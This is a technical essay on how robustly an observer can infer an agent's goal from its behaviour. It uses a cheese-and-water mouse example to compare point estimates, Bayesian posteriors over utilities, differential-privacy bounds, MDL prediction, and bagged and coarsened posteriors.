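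A bigger difference is that both theorems concern observed policies that some candidate predicts exactly. In the cheese and water example, the two goals predict that the mouse goes to the cheese with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. These predictions are far apart, so the model is robust by Theorem 2. Yet the winner still jumps at an observed probability of 0.484. Neither goal predicts that value exactly, so the theorems don't apply there. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't prove that a rule with a simplicity penalty makes large jumps, and Theorem 2 can't rule them out, but the example shows that they can happen.

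In their one discussion of simplicity, Skalse and Abate say that if the true reward is probably simple and the observer looks for simple rewards, the inferred reward will probably be close to the true one, provided that the model is robust when restricted to simple reward functions. Someone would still have to show this robustness for any particular language and environment.

An observer can also make mistaken assumptions about the agent. Getting α wrong in a Boltzmann-rational model does no harm, because it only rescales the inferred reward, but a small error in the discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred goal. Suppose an agent can travel from a first state to a third either directly or through a second. If we raise the reward for entering the second state by γx and lower the reward for leaving it by x, the changes cancel for an agent with discount factor γ, and its behaviour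 stays the same. But if γ = 0.90 and x = 1,000, the same changes make the indirect route 910 − 900 = 10 units worse for an agent with discount factor 0.91, and increasing x makes this difference as large as we like. An observer who is off by 0.01 about the discount factor therefore can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is the distance between a goal and complete indifference. The same holds for arbitrarily small mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes.

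All of these are worst-case results. One bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, so they don't show that large errors are common. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions might avoid the problem with the discount factor, but warn that the true reward must not be among those ruled out.

### Conditions under which the error stays small

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe the reward with a list of numerical parameters, θ, and assume the observer picks the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. They ask how far off the chosen parameters are if the observer's model of the person is slightly wrong.

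Their worst case is as bad as Skalse and Abate's. For any set of observed actions and any model, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every reward, but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. They claim an error of more than 71 per cent of the possible range. That can't hold when the inferred value lies in the middle of the range, but the construction does give an error of at least half the range. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter near 0 means they prefer low numbers, while one near 1 means they prefer high numbers. The person prefers low numbers but vastly overrates an interval around 1, which is so narrow that this barely changes the policy overall. If an observer sees only one choice and it is 1, they infer that the person prefers high numbers.

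Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions the observer happens to see. The construction also needs a continuous range of actions. It doesn't work for a mouse with two turns at each junction, because making one turn much more probable changes the mouse's whole policy at that junction.

Their positive result needs two assumptions. One is that a single set of parameters fits the data best. The other is *strong log-concavity*, which means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

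expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true policy and the model

where the divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions in the states the person actually visits. As the model improves, this limit on the error shrinks in proportion.

The best estimate jumps when the likelihood has two separate peaks and the lower one overtakes the higher, as with cheese and water. Log-concavity rules this out because it allows only one peak. Hong and colleagues admit that the condition can fail in ordinary problems. In their example, a 3 by 3 grid, going up from the centre is best if the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing the agent go up is then evidence for both ranges.

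They tested the prediction in simulations. In three grids of 8 by 4 squares, an agent could try to reach a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, while avoiding lava. It moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The observer assumed the agent was noisily rational and inferred the goal's value from 64 possible values between 1 and 4. In fact, the agent either underestimated how often it would slip or gave too little weight to future rewards. In both cases, small differences between the agent's policy and the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred value.

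Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer which of 32 possible positions the pad was in, using 10,000 observations at a time. The players either misjudged their engines or were still learning. In a final test, Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers made the observer's model more like this policy.

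These experiments are encouraging, but each had only one unknown number. In the grids that number was always positive, so no candidate described an agent that wanted to avoid the goal, and the observer couldn't have mistakenly inferred the opposite goal.

Skalse and Abate object to both the distance and the assumption of a single best answer. The distance is the ordinary numerical distance between parameters, which can be tiny for opposite goals. Suppose the earlier mouse, which values cheese at 0.01, has a slight habit of turning away, so that it goes to the cheese with probability 0.495 where the model predicts 0.505. The observer then infers a value of −0.01. If values can range from −1 to 1, the bound limits the squared error to about 0.001. The actual squared error is 0.0004, so the bound holds, but an assistant that acted on the inferred goal would avoid the cheese every time. Skalse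 and Abate also say that in most real cases there is no single best answer, because several reward functions fit the data equally well. Hong and colleagues call their own assumption "rather strong" and recommend better measures of reward similarity for future work.

### Kosoy's conjecture

The failures so far involve faint preferences, rewards that the observed behaviour can't reveal, and policies that no candidate explains well. One might hope that these failures disappear for a system that pursues its goal very competently. Kosoy conjectured something like this for g, her measure of goal-directed intelligence.

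Take a goal U with beliefs ζ, and any small loss ε. According to the conjecture, there is a level g such that the following holds for every policy with intelligence of at least g by U and ζ. If the policy also has intelligence of at least g by some other goal V with its own beliefs, then

U's value for V's best policy ≥ U's value for U's best policy − ε

Utilities here lie between 0 and 1, and U's values are averages under ζ, so the conjecture directly limits regret. Even if the best explanation jumped between U and V, an assistant that acted on V would still achieve nearly the highest possible value of U. Because ζ can cover many environments, the limit would include losses in new settings, although a large loss in a very improbable setting would hardly affect the average.

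When Kosoy proposed the conjecture, a commenter objected that it wouldn't let us infer the goal, because two different utility functions could still have the same best policy. She replied that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, which doesn't require identifying it. If an agent already behaves optimally, copying its policy would be enough. She hoped for a stronger result, in which an observer could watch an agent that is optimal given limited computing power and produce a policy that is optimal given more. She added that she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work.

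She gave no counterexample there, but the statement could fail. Suppose a mouse solves one set of very hard puzzles for cheese and an unrelated set for water. Any policy that gets as much cheese must solve the first set, so the mouse counts as highly intelligent under the goal "wants cheese". It also does under "wants water", because of the second set. But a policy can be perfect for water and leave every cheese puzzle unsolved, which gives it maximal regret under the cheese goal. The natural repair is to consider only the goals that explain the policy best. "Wants both" accounts for all the puzzles with a slightly longer description, so it should explain the policy better than either goal alone.

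*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a uniqueness conjecture, that two goals with the same ideal policy must be locally equivalent. Readers soon found counterexamples. One asked whether it would make any difference to slightly change the utility of situations the best policy never reaches, such as scoring a strange position in the board game Go at −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as stated. For any goal, one can pick an action that the ideal policy never takes and set the utility of everything after that action to zero, and the same policy remains ideal.

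Another reader constructed two goals that depend on how long the history follows a simple pattern. Under plausible assumptions about the prior, always choosing the same action is best for both goals, even though they aren't locally equivalent. That policy is so simple that it has little intelligence by Kosoy's measure. The reader suspected that the problem would persist for highly intelligent policies but had trouble constructing an example.

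These counterexamples refute uniqueness, but jumps could be harmless without it. In Kosoy's example, an assistant that follows the ideal policy shared by both goals loses nothing under either. The difference appears only if someone else takes the forbidden action first. What happens next may then matter a great deal under one goal and not at all under the other.

Even a corrected conjecture might apply to few real agents. Another reader pointed out that a program that plans almost perfectly for U can be short. It needs a general planning method, the goal itself and a number that sets the precision, and even a very large number can have a short description. Such a program is extremely competent but has a low g, because its description is hardly longer than its goal's. Kosoy agreed and said she regards the version without limits on computation as a toy model.

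## Does a posterior over utilities remove the jump?

An observer who names a single goal has to switch at some point, but one who reports probabilities can shift them gradually. Written out in full, the posterior over utilities is

P(U | π) = 2^(βS(U, π)) / Σ 2^(βS(V, π))

where the sum runs over all candidates V. If there are only two candidates, A and B, all that matters is A's lead in score, m:

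P(A) = 1 / (1 + 2^(−βm))

Each bit of lead multiplies the odds on A by 2^β, so at β = 1 a bit of score counts as much as a bit of evidence in Bayes' rule. At β = 0 the behaviour makes no difference, and both candidates have probability one half. As β grows, smaller leads become decisive. A lead of 0.1 bits gives A a probability of 52 per cent at β = 1 and 99.9 per cent at β = 100. As β goes to infinity, the posterior becomes the point estimate, and the probability is split only if the two scores tie exactly.

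In the example of the mouse that visits either cheese or water, the best explanation switches from cheese to water as p falls from 0.49 to 0.48. At β = 1, the probability of "wants cheese" falls from 62 to 41 per cent over the same interval. Over the wider interval from p = 0.50 to p = 0.46, it falls from 80 to 11 per cent, taking every value in between. The argument that every rule must jump somewhere doesn't apply here, because it was about rules that return one utility function with a finite description, and a probability can take any of uncountably many values.

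### How far the posterior can move

Suppose that changing the policy from π to π′ moves no candidate's score by more than δ bits. The numerator of U's probability then changes by a factor of at most 2^(βδ) in either direction. So does every term in the denominator, and therefore their sum. In the worst case the numerator rises while the denominator falls, or the reverse, which gives

2^(−2βδ) ≤ P(U | π′) / P(U | π) ≤ 2^(2βδ)

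This bound doesn't depend on the margin, so it holds even at a tie, where the margin lemma guarantees nothing. The same reasoning applies to the odds for or against any group of candidates, so the probability of a candidate or group can't change by more than (2^(βδ) − 1)/(2^(βδ) + 1). At β = 1, a one-bit change in the scores can move a probability by at most a third, for instance from 1/3 to 2/3, and a 0.1-bit change by at most 3.5 percentage points.

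The mouse comes very close to this limit. Between p = 0.49 and p = 0.48, each score moves by 0.634 bits, in opposite directions, so the limit is 21.6 points. The actual change is the same to the nearest tenth.

A posterior over utilities removes the jump that comes from picking the single best utility function, but not a jump in the fit itself. For example, the grid mouse's tail-probability fit for cheese drops from 2 bits to 0.42 bits when its success rate reaches exactly one half. If the constant function is the only other candidate, the odds on cheese then fall at once by a factor of three (at β = 1).

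### The exponential mechanism

The bound comes from a 2007 paper on privacy, *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, in which McSherry and Talwar looked for ways to run an auction where no single participant has much influence on the outcome. *Differential privacy* is the requirement that a published result hardly depend on any one person's data.

Auctions make this difficult because the best price can jump. Suppose a seller can make unlimited copies of a film and must charge everyone the same price. Ten buyers would each pay up to $2 and an eleventh up to $30. A price of $2 brings in $22 and a price of $30 brings in $30, so $30 is best. If the eleventh buyer stays away, the best price is $2. One person's bid changes the price fifteenfold, which reveals that she took part and gives her a reason to lie about what she would pay. Adding a little noise to the price doesn't help, since at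 $30.01 nobody buys.

The *exponential mechanism* adds randomness to the choice of price instead. It gives each possible answer a score (here, the revenue) and draws an answer with probability proportional to e^(ε × score). The *sensitivity* is the most that one person's data can change any answer's score. As Jinshuo (2020) states the theorem, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(2 × sensitivity × ε). If we replace the data with a policy, the answer with a utility function and ε with β ln 2, the mechanism's distribution becomes the posterior over utilities, and the theorem becomes the bound above. *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy* (Ilvento, 2019) also uses powers of 2, but for a practical reason, since careless implementations in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic can destroy the privacy guarantee.

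The bound limits the ratio of two probabilities rather than their difference because ratios protect rare cases, as Wasserman and Zhou (2008) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*. If a result has probability one in a million for one database and one in a thousand for another, the difference is tiny, but seeing that result almost identifies the database. Wasserman and Zhou also show that the bound limits how well someone who sees only the output can test whether a record has one value or another. If the test raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, it detects the second value at most 5 × e^α per cent of the time, where e^α is the largest ratio the mechanism allows. For the mouse at p = 0.49 and p = 0.48, the ratio is at most 2.41, so a test with 5 per cent false alarms that used one randomly drawn goal to tell the two mice apart would detect the second at most about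 12 per cent of the time.

Privacy requires the random draw, but an observer of the mouse can report the probabilities instead. If the observer draws a goal at random, the distribution is stable, but the goal can differ from one draw to the next. At p = 0.484, two draws for the same mouse disagree about half the time.

The bound can also be too loose, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. In an example from Jinshuo, the score of answer y for data x is either x + y or 100x + y, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The second score is a hundred times as sensitive to the data, but both give the same probabilities because the x term is the same for both answers and cancels. A wrong turn that lowers the fit of every candidate by 5 bits also leaves the posterior unchanged, though the bound would allow a factor of 1,024 at β = 1. We can tighten the bound by replacing 2δ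 with the gap between the largest and smallest change in score, counting gains as positive and losses as negative.

### What stability costs

A lower β makes the posterior more stable, but it also gives more probability to goals that explain the behaviour badly. With N candidates, the chance of drawing one whose score is more than

(log2 N + t) / β

bits below the best is at most 2^(−t). To see why, call the best score S*. A candidate that far behind has a weight of less than 2^(βS*) × 2^(−t) / N. There are fewer than N such candidates, so together they weigh less than 2^(βS*) × 2^(−t). The best candidate alone weighs 2^(βS*), so their share of the total is below 2^(−t).

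The table below compares the two guarantees for 1,024 candidates and t = 7. The middle column assumes that no score moves by more than one bit.

| β | Largest factor by which a probability can change | Score shortfall exceeded less than 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 4.25 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 17 bits |
| 0.5 | 2 | 34 bits |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 170 bits |

Halving β halves the exponent in the stability bound and doubles the shortfall, so their product does not depend on β. In a maze with 100 two-way junctions, no goal's fit can exceed 100 bits, so a guarantee of staying within 170 bits of the best is almost useless.

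### The fifth mistake

The contest between "wants cheese" and the same goal with every mistake listed as an exception is a good test, because at λ = 0.7 a single mistake decides it. With four mistakes in 100 choices the plain goal leads by 0.37 bits, and with five it trails by 0.93. If these are the only two candidates, the plain goal's probability is as follows (the numbers are still made up):

| Mistakes | Point estimate | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
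|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain goal | 100% | 97% | 70% |
| 3 | plain goal | 100% | 77% | 58% |
| 4 | plain goal | 93% | 56% | 52% |
| 5 | exception list | 0.2% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 | exception list | 0.0% | 19% | 41% |
| 10 | exception list | 0.0% | 1% | 25% |

At β = 1, the fifth mistake lowers the probability of the plain goal by 22 percentage points, compared with 21 for the fourth and 16 for the sixth. So the fifth mistake, which completely changes the point estimate, does not stand out to an observer who reports probabilities. At β = 10, the jump is almost as sharp as before. At β = 0.25, it has nearly gone, but the observer can't say much about the mouse, since even after a single mistake the plain goal has a probability of only 70 per cent.

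These figures don't show that the exception list after five mistakes is a different utility function from the one after four. The stability bound applies to each separately. Before the fifth mistake, the four-item list fits the behaviour perfectly. The mistake is its first error, which in this maze reduces its fit by log2 101 ≈ 6.66 bits. The five-item list's fit improves by the same amount. With δ = 6.66 and β = 1, the bound allows a candidate's probability to change by a factor of 2^(2 × 6.66) ≈ 101², or about 10,200, so it guarantees almost nothing.

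Nor is the bound merely being cautious. With the plain goal and both lists as candidates, the probabilities at β = 1 are:

| Candidate | After four mistakes | After the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese | 56.3% | 32.8% |
| Wants cheese, with the first four mistakes as exceptions | 43.6% | 4.9% |
| Wants cheese, with all five as exceptions | 0.05% | 62.3% |

One wrong turn raises the probability of the five-item list more than a thousandfold. The posterior probability that the mouse wants cheese without exceptions changes only slightly, but the posterior over which exceptions it makes changes sharply.

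A lower β would also limit this. At β = 0.1, the bound allows a factor of only 2.5. But a lower β also weakens the evidence in all other cases, including those where it was good. Later mistakes lower the fit less than the first, so a single noisy action most affects the probability of a candidate that fits perfectly. The sensitivity can be far greater with a simplicity prior over policies. In the maze with the locked boxes, the fourth mistake lowers the plain goal's fit by 950 bits, and the bound allows a factor of 2^1900.

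### Why β can't be lowered at will

The list of candidates has been finite so far. If every computable utility function is a candidate, the weights may sum to infinity, and then we can't turn them into probabilities. With λ = 1, the sum is infinite whenever β is below 1.

The proof starts from a standard fact, which *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory* (Tadaki, 2008) cites. Every string of n bits has a program of at most n + 2 log2 n + c bits that outputs it, where c is a constant. The extra bits mark where the string ends. Each string of n bits defines a utility function that equals 1 if the mouse's first n turns spell out that string, with left as 0 and right as 1. This gives 2^n different utility functions, each with a description length of at most n + 2 log2 n + c', where c' is a constant slightly larger than c.

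Tail-probability fit is never negative, so the score of any candidate is at least −K(U) and its weight is at least 2^(−βK(U)). The 2^n functions together therefore weigh at least

2^n × 2^(−β(n + 2 log2 n + c)) = 2^((1 − β)n) / (n^(2β) × 2^(βc))

If β is below 1, the numerator of this fraction grows exponentially with n, while the denominator grows only as a power of n. The total weight of the functions for a single n therefore grows without bound as n increases, so the full sum is infinite.

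At β = 1, the weights 2^(−K(U)) add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. The posterior then exists as long as the fit has an upper limit, which it does whenever the prior over policies gives π a positive probability. For other values of λ, βλ must be at least 1. The contest at λ = 0.7 and β = 1 fails this condition, and it had a posterior only because there were so few candidates. With all computable utilities as candidates, β would have to be at least 1.43, which would change the two-candidate figures for four and five mistakes from 56 and 34 per cent to 59 and 29 per cent.

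Tadaki proves the corresponding result for sums over programs and interprets it physically. Program length corresponds to energy and 1/β to temperature, which is why β is called the *inverse temperature*. The sum of the weights, which physicists call a partition function, is finite up to a temperature of 1 and infinite above it. Above that temperature, β is less than 1, so each extra bit of length doubles the number of available programs but reduces their weights by less than half. The long programs together therefore always outweigh the short ones. *Chaitin's Omega and an Algorithmic Phase Transition* (2019) treats the boundary as a critical point, like the temperature at which a material changes state, and notes that the Solomonoff prior is exactly at that point.

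An observer who wants a softer posterior can limit the candidates to descriptions of at most, say, 50 bits, but the posterior then depends on that limit. In the maze with twenty junctions, "counts pieces of cheese" scores 12 bits, so at β = 0.5 it has a weight of 2^6 = 64. Suppose that there are 2^40 goals with 50-bit descriptions. Even if none of them fits the behaviour at all, each has a weight of 2^(−25), and their total weight is 2^15 = 32,768. The cheese-counter would then get less than 0.2 per cent of the probability, although at β = 1 its weight is 4,096 and the total for these goals is about 0.001. Lowering the limit to 30 bits would change the posterior again, even if the mouse behaved in exactly the same way.

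One can also raise λ as β falls, keeping βλ at 1. The weights become 2^(βF(U, π) − K(U)), so the simplicity prior stays at full strength and only the evidence from behaviour counts for less. The sum is then finite even with infinitely many candidates, and the stability bound still holds because changing the policy doesn't change any description length. In the bound on lost fit, the top candidate's description length K replaces log2 N. The chance of drawing a goal whose fit is more than (K + t)/β bits below the top candidate's is then at most 2^(−t).

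The drawback is a bias towards indifference. With the four candidates for the twenty-junction maze, this posterior assigns the cheese-counter a probability of 88 per cent at β = 0.5. Below β = 0.35, the constant function becomes more probable than the cheese-counter, even though the mouse found every piece of cheese.

### Predicting with one goal or with all of them

If we ascribe a goal in order to predict behavior, we can compare the two approaches by how many errors they make. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, study an observer who sees a sequence of symbols one at a time and predicts the next. The observer has a countable list of models, each with a prior weight. If that weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length of the model's description in bits, then the model with the highest posterior probability gives the shortest combined description of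 itself and the data. Predicting with that model is therefore called *minimum description length*, or MDL. The alternative, the *Bayesian mixture*, averages the predictions of all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

At each step they take the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of each possible symbol, and they add up the expected values over all time. If the true process is on the list with prior weight w, then

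total error of the Bayesian mixture ≤ ln(1/w)

total error of MDL ≤ 1/w + ln(1/w)

The first bound goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on universal prediction. If the true model has an 8-bit description (w = 1/256), the first bound is 5.5 and the second is 261.5. For a 20-bit description, they are 13.9 and about a million. The second bound applies to a version of MDL that finds a new best description for each possible next symbol and compares the results. Picking one model and using its predictions, as someone who names a single goal would, has a limit of the same order, a constant multiple of 1/w.

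Both totals are finite, so both methods converge on the true probabilities. But one of their examples shows that MDL can really be that slow. Adapted to the mouse, the example has 1,024 equally simple candidates. One always goes to the cheese, as the real mouse does. Each of the other 1,023 goes to the cheese up to some visit and to the water from then on, with a different visit for each. Each visit rules out the one candidate that would have switched then and leaves the others tied. The MDL rule compares the best model that predicts cheese next with the best one that predicts water next. These tie for 1,023 visits in a row, so the rule predicts cheese with probability one half each time, and its total error is 511.5. The mixture starts by giving the water a probability of 1/1,024, since only one candidate predicts it, and its total error is about 1.3.

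An observer who names one goal could do even worse. If the goals that switch earlier are very slightly simpler, the leading candidate is always the one that is about to switch. The observer then predicts water with certainty before each of the 1,023 visits, is wrong every time, and names a new goal after each one. The mixture's predictions barely change over most of these visits, because no single candidate has much weight.

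The ascribed goal may also never settle. In another of their examples, adapted to the mouse, two models both predict that it will go to the cheese with increasing reliability. One gives probabilities of 3/4, 3/4, 15/16, 15/16 and so on, and the other gives 1/2, 7/8, 7/8, 31/32 and so on, so they alternate in giving the higher probability. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the ratio of their likelihoods alternates between values above and below its limit, getting closer each time. With suitable prior weights, the more probable model therefore keeps changing forever. But both posterior probabilities approach one half, and the models' predictions become practically the same, so it doesn't matter which model is more probable.

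Poland and Hutter also give conditions under which the winner settles with probability one. It does so if every model treats successive symbols as independent and every possible symbol has a probability of at least some fixed positive number in the true process. The first and second models of the mouse both break the latter condition, because the mouse's chance of visiting the water shrinks towards zero.

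A longer version, Poland and Hutter (2005), *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, shows that the gap can be exponential even with simple candidates, where every model is just a biased coin. But as they note in the shorter paper, MDL's error with coins accumulates slowly, about as it would for mixtures over a continuous range of coins, whereas in the example with the 1,023 switching mice it grows at every step. The mixture is also harder to use in practice. According to *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, in many cases nobody can compute it exactly, and even a good approximation takes a lot of computation.

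These bounds apply to models that assign a proper probability to each action, such as a goal with a fixed error rate. They don't apply to tail-probability fit, which isn't a likelihood. They also require the true process to be on the list. Poland and Hutter say this condition is generally essential for both the mixture and MDL, although a model sufficiently close to the truth can be enough for good predictions. If a mouse goes to the cheese 48.4 per cent of the time, and the observer considers only models in which it goes there 90 or 10 per cent of the time, no model on the list is close enough.

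## When does a posterior flip as well?

A posterior over utilities changes gradually as the scores change, but a small change in behaviour can change the scores a lot. Suppose the mouse goes to either cheese or water on each visit, both goals allow for 10 per cent errors, and "wants cheese" is 2 bits simpler. At β = 1, an even split of 20 visits gives "wants cheese" a probability of 80 per cent. Each visit changes the odds by a factor of nine in favour of the goal it matches, so switching one visit from cheese to water would reduce the odds of "wants cheese" by a factor of 81, from 4:1 to 4:81, and its probability to about 5 per cent.

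This doesn't violate the stability bound, which limits how far a probability can move when no score moves by more than δ. The trouble is that δ grows with the length of the history. For n visits, the lead of "wants cheese" is

S(cheese) − S(water) = 2 + n × 3.17 × (2p − 1)

With 20 visits, the probability of "wants cheese" falls from 99 to 1 per cent as p falls from 0.537 to 0.432. With 1,000 visits, the same fall happens between 0.5007 and 0.4986. This range is about 2.1/n wide for n visits, so the posterior flips more abruptly as visits accumulate. More visits act like a higher β, except that they strengthen only the evidence and leave the 2 bits for simplicity unchanged. With unlimited data, the posterior flips as abruptly as the point estimate.

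Hardening is usually what we want. After 1,000 visits, a mouse that goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time has given about 2,500 bits of evidence for "wants cheese", and no small change in its behaviour could reverse that. Hardening is a problem when none of the candidate utility functions is right.

### An indifferent mouse

Suppose a mouse doesn't mind whether it gets cheese or water and chooses between them at random, with equal probability, on each of 1,000 visits. If the observer knew that p was exactly one half, "wants cheese" would lead by 2 bits however long the history was. But the observer sees only the visits, which rarely split evenly. Let D be the number of cheese visits minus the number of water visits. D has mean 0 and standard deviation √1,000 ≈ 31.6, so a split of 516 to 484 is typical. The lead of "wants cheese" is 2 + 3.17 × D bits, so a typical imbalance contributes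 31.6 × 3.17 ≈ 100 bits, or odds of about 10^30 to 1.

The odds stay within 1,000 to 1 in either direction only if the lead is between −9.97 and 9.97 bits, which requires D to be between −3.8 and 2.5. D is always even here, so it must be −2, 0 or 2. These values have a combined probability of 7.6 per cent. In the other 92.4 per cent of repetitions, the posterior favours one goal by more than 1,000 to 1. That goal is cheese half the time and water the other half.

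| Visits | Typical imbalance (visits) | Its weight (bits) | Repetitions with odds above 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 14 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 100 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 317 | 98% |

More data make this worse. The posterior is then as unstable as a point estimate and more misleading, since it also claims near certainty.

Adding the right candidate, "values both equally", fixes the problem even if it takes 12 bits, which makes it more complex than either rival. It predicts coin flips, so its fit, measured as the gain over coin flips, is 0 and its score is −12. With 516 cheese visits and 484 water visits, "wants cheese" has a fit of 516 × 0.848 − 484 × 2.322 = −686 bits and a score of −694, and "wants water" scores −798. The new candidate therefore leads by 682 bits. "Wants cheese" would score higher only with 732 or more cheese visits, which is over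 14 standard deviations above the average.

So the fault was in the list of candidates, which didn't include the truth. The posterior only compares candidates with one another, so it can't show that all of them are bad. The observer may not know which candidate is missing. Adding "values both equally" helps with mice that are close to indifferent, but a mouse that goes to the cheese 73 per cent of the time is described about equally badly by "wants cheese" and "values both equally". After 1,000 visits, the posterior would favour one of these two by more than 1,000 to 1 about four times in five, and chance would again decide which.

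### Overconfidence among wrong models

Biologists ran into this problem when they used Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees. They often got probabilities close to 100 per cent, even for trees that contradicted each other. To explain this, *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) analyses a fair coin with two candidate models, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability of a model lies between 1 and 99 per cent in only 27 per cent of datasets. After a million tosses, it lies in that range in fewer than 1 per cent of datasets.

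An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie has similar effects. If the first model's probability is 0.42 instead of 0.4, it is closer to the truth and the posterior eventually favours it. Yet after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a posterior probability above 99 per cent in 14.8 per cent of datasets. The share of such datasets exceeds 1 per cent for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

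The same happened with simulated DNA from four species. The true tree had one very short branch, and the model of how DNA changes was slightly wrong. With 1,000 DNA positions, a wrong tree got a probability above 99 per cent in 3.8 per cent of 1,000 simulations. This rose to 16.6 per cent with 10,000 positions, then fell to zero with a million.

Equally wrong models don't always produce such extreme results. According to Yang and Zhu, it depends on whether the models still make different predictions once their free parameters have settled on the best values. If the models become practically identical, the posterior probability varies from dataset to dataset but doesn't pile up at 0 and 1. The observer of the mouse can use this by letting the error rate vary between 0 and 50 per cent instead of fixing it at 10 per cent. For the indifferent mouse, the estimated error rate is then close to 50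 per cent under both goals, so both predict the same thing. Odds above 1,000 to 1 now occur in less than 1 per cent of repetitions, down from 92 per cent. The probability of "wants cheese" still depends on chance, but the observer can see from the estimated error rate that the mouse hardly prefers either option.

One could also blame the extreme probabilities on the observer, who left out the true model. Yang and Zhu acknowledge this view but object that a method shouldn't be so sensitive to its assumptions. One remedy they discuss for trees is to add the missing candidate, which would mean allowing trees in which several species split off at exactly the same moment. Biologists may find such trees implausible.

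Published studies show the same overconfidence. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, reexamined a comparison of nine versions of a standard macroeconomic model, in which one version had a probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times and recomputed the probabilities. A version reached 0.99 in only 35 per cent of the samples, and five different versions did so at least once. They also reanalysed brain scans of 25 people listening to speech. The original data gave a probability of 1.00 that sound enters the network through one particular region, but some resampled datasets conclusively supported a different region.

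For linear regression, Oelrich and colleagues prove that the odds vary most between samples when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they have a lot of flexibility that they don't share, and when they underestimate how variable the data are. The mouse's two goals make opposite predictions, and each predicts errors on 10 per cent of visits when the real figure is 50. If each predicted errors on 40 per cent of visits, a typical imbalance in 1,000 visits would shift the odds by 18 bits instead of 100.

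### Averaging over resampled behaviour

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) proposes averaging the posterior over many artificial datasets. From a history of n visits, the observer draws n visits at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some visits appear several times and others not at all. The observer computes the posterior for this new history, repeats the process about 100 times, and averages the results to get the *bagged posterior*.

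When the 20 visits are split evenly, the bagged probability of "wants cheese" is 56 per cent. Moving one visit to the water lowers it to 38 per cent, whereas the ordinary posterior falls from 80 to 5 per cent.

Huggins and Miller prove that if two models are equally wrong but make different predictions, the ordinary posterior probability of either one approaches 0 or 1 as the data grow, each with probability one half. If each artificial history has n visits, the same number as the real data, the bagged probability is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It settles at one half if the number of visits in each artificial history grows more slowly than n but faster than √n. With 516 cheese visits out of 1,000, the bagged probability of "wants cheese" is about 85 per cent if each artificial history has 1,000 visits, and about 68 per cent if it has 178, which is n^0.75. Huggins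 and Miller recommend n^0.95 as a default, and n^0.75 when the models are probably far from the truth and there are plenty of data.

Bagging also helps when one model is better than the other. If the better model's average lead is twice the standard deviation of that lead, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favours the worse model in about 1 dataset in 50. The bagged posterior gives the better model a probability below 10 per cent in only about 7 datasets in 100,000.

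They tested the method on DNA from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of how the sequences evolve. For each model, they found the smallest set of trees with 99 per cent of the probability. With ordinary posteriors, these sets had no overlap for many pairs of models, so the models' results contradicted each other. With bagged posteriors, every pair overlapped, typically by 30 to 50 per cent. Very vague posteriors would overlap too, so they also checked the bagged results against the two trees favoured by the most flexible DNA model. Those trees had substantial probability under all the models except the one for amino acids.

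Resampling takes about 100 times as much computation, though the runs can go in parallel, and it gives more cautious probabilities even when one of the models is correct. The theory assumes independent observations. If a mouse strictly alternates between cheese and water, resampling single visits destroys the pattern. One could resample blocks of visits instead, but Huggins and Miller leave the theory for that to future work.

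### Allowing for a mismatch between data and model

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that follow one of the models. Conditioning on the ideal data being equal to the observed data would then be wrong, so they condition only on the two being close, which gives the *coarsened posterior*.

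They measure closeness by relative entropy, which depends on how often each outcome occurs in the two datasets. Since nobody knows how much corruption to expect, they give the allowed distance an exponential distribution with mean 1/n₀, where the observer chooses n₀. A good approximation to the result is to raise each model's likelihood to the power

ζ = 1 / (1 + n/n₀)

For the mouse, this multiplies the predictive fit by ζ and leaves the description length unchanged. The history then counts as n × ζ visits, which is never more than n₀.

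In their example, a laboratory tests whether an outcome has a probability of exactly one half. To tolerate errors of about 0.02 in the observed frequency, they set n₀ = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. When corruption shifts the frequency to 0.51, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects one half, but the coarsened posterior still favours it. At 0.56, both reject it once there are enough data.

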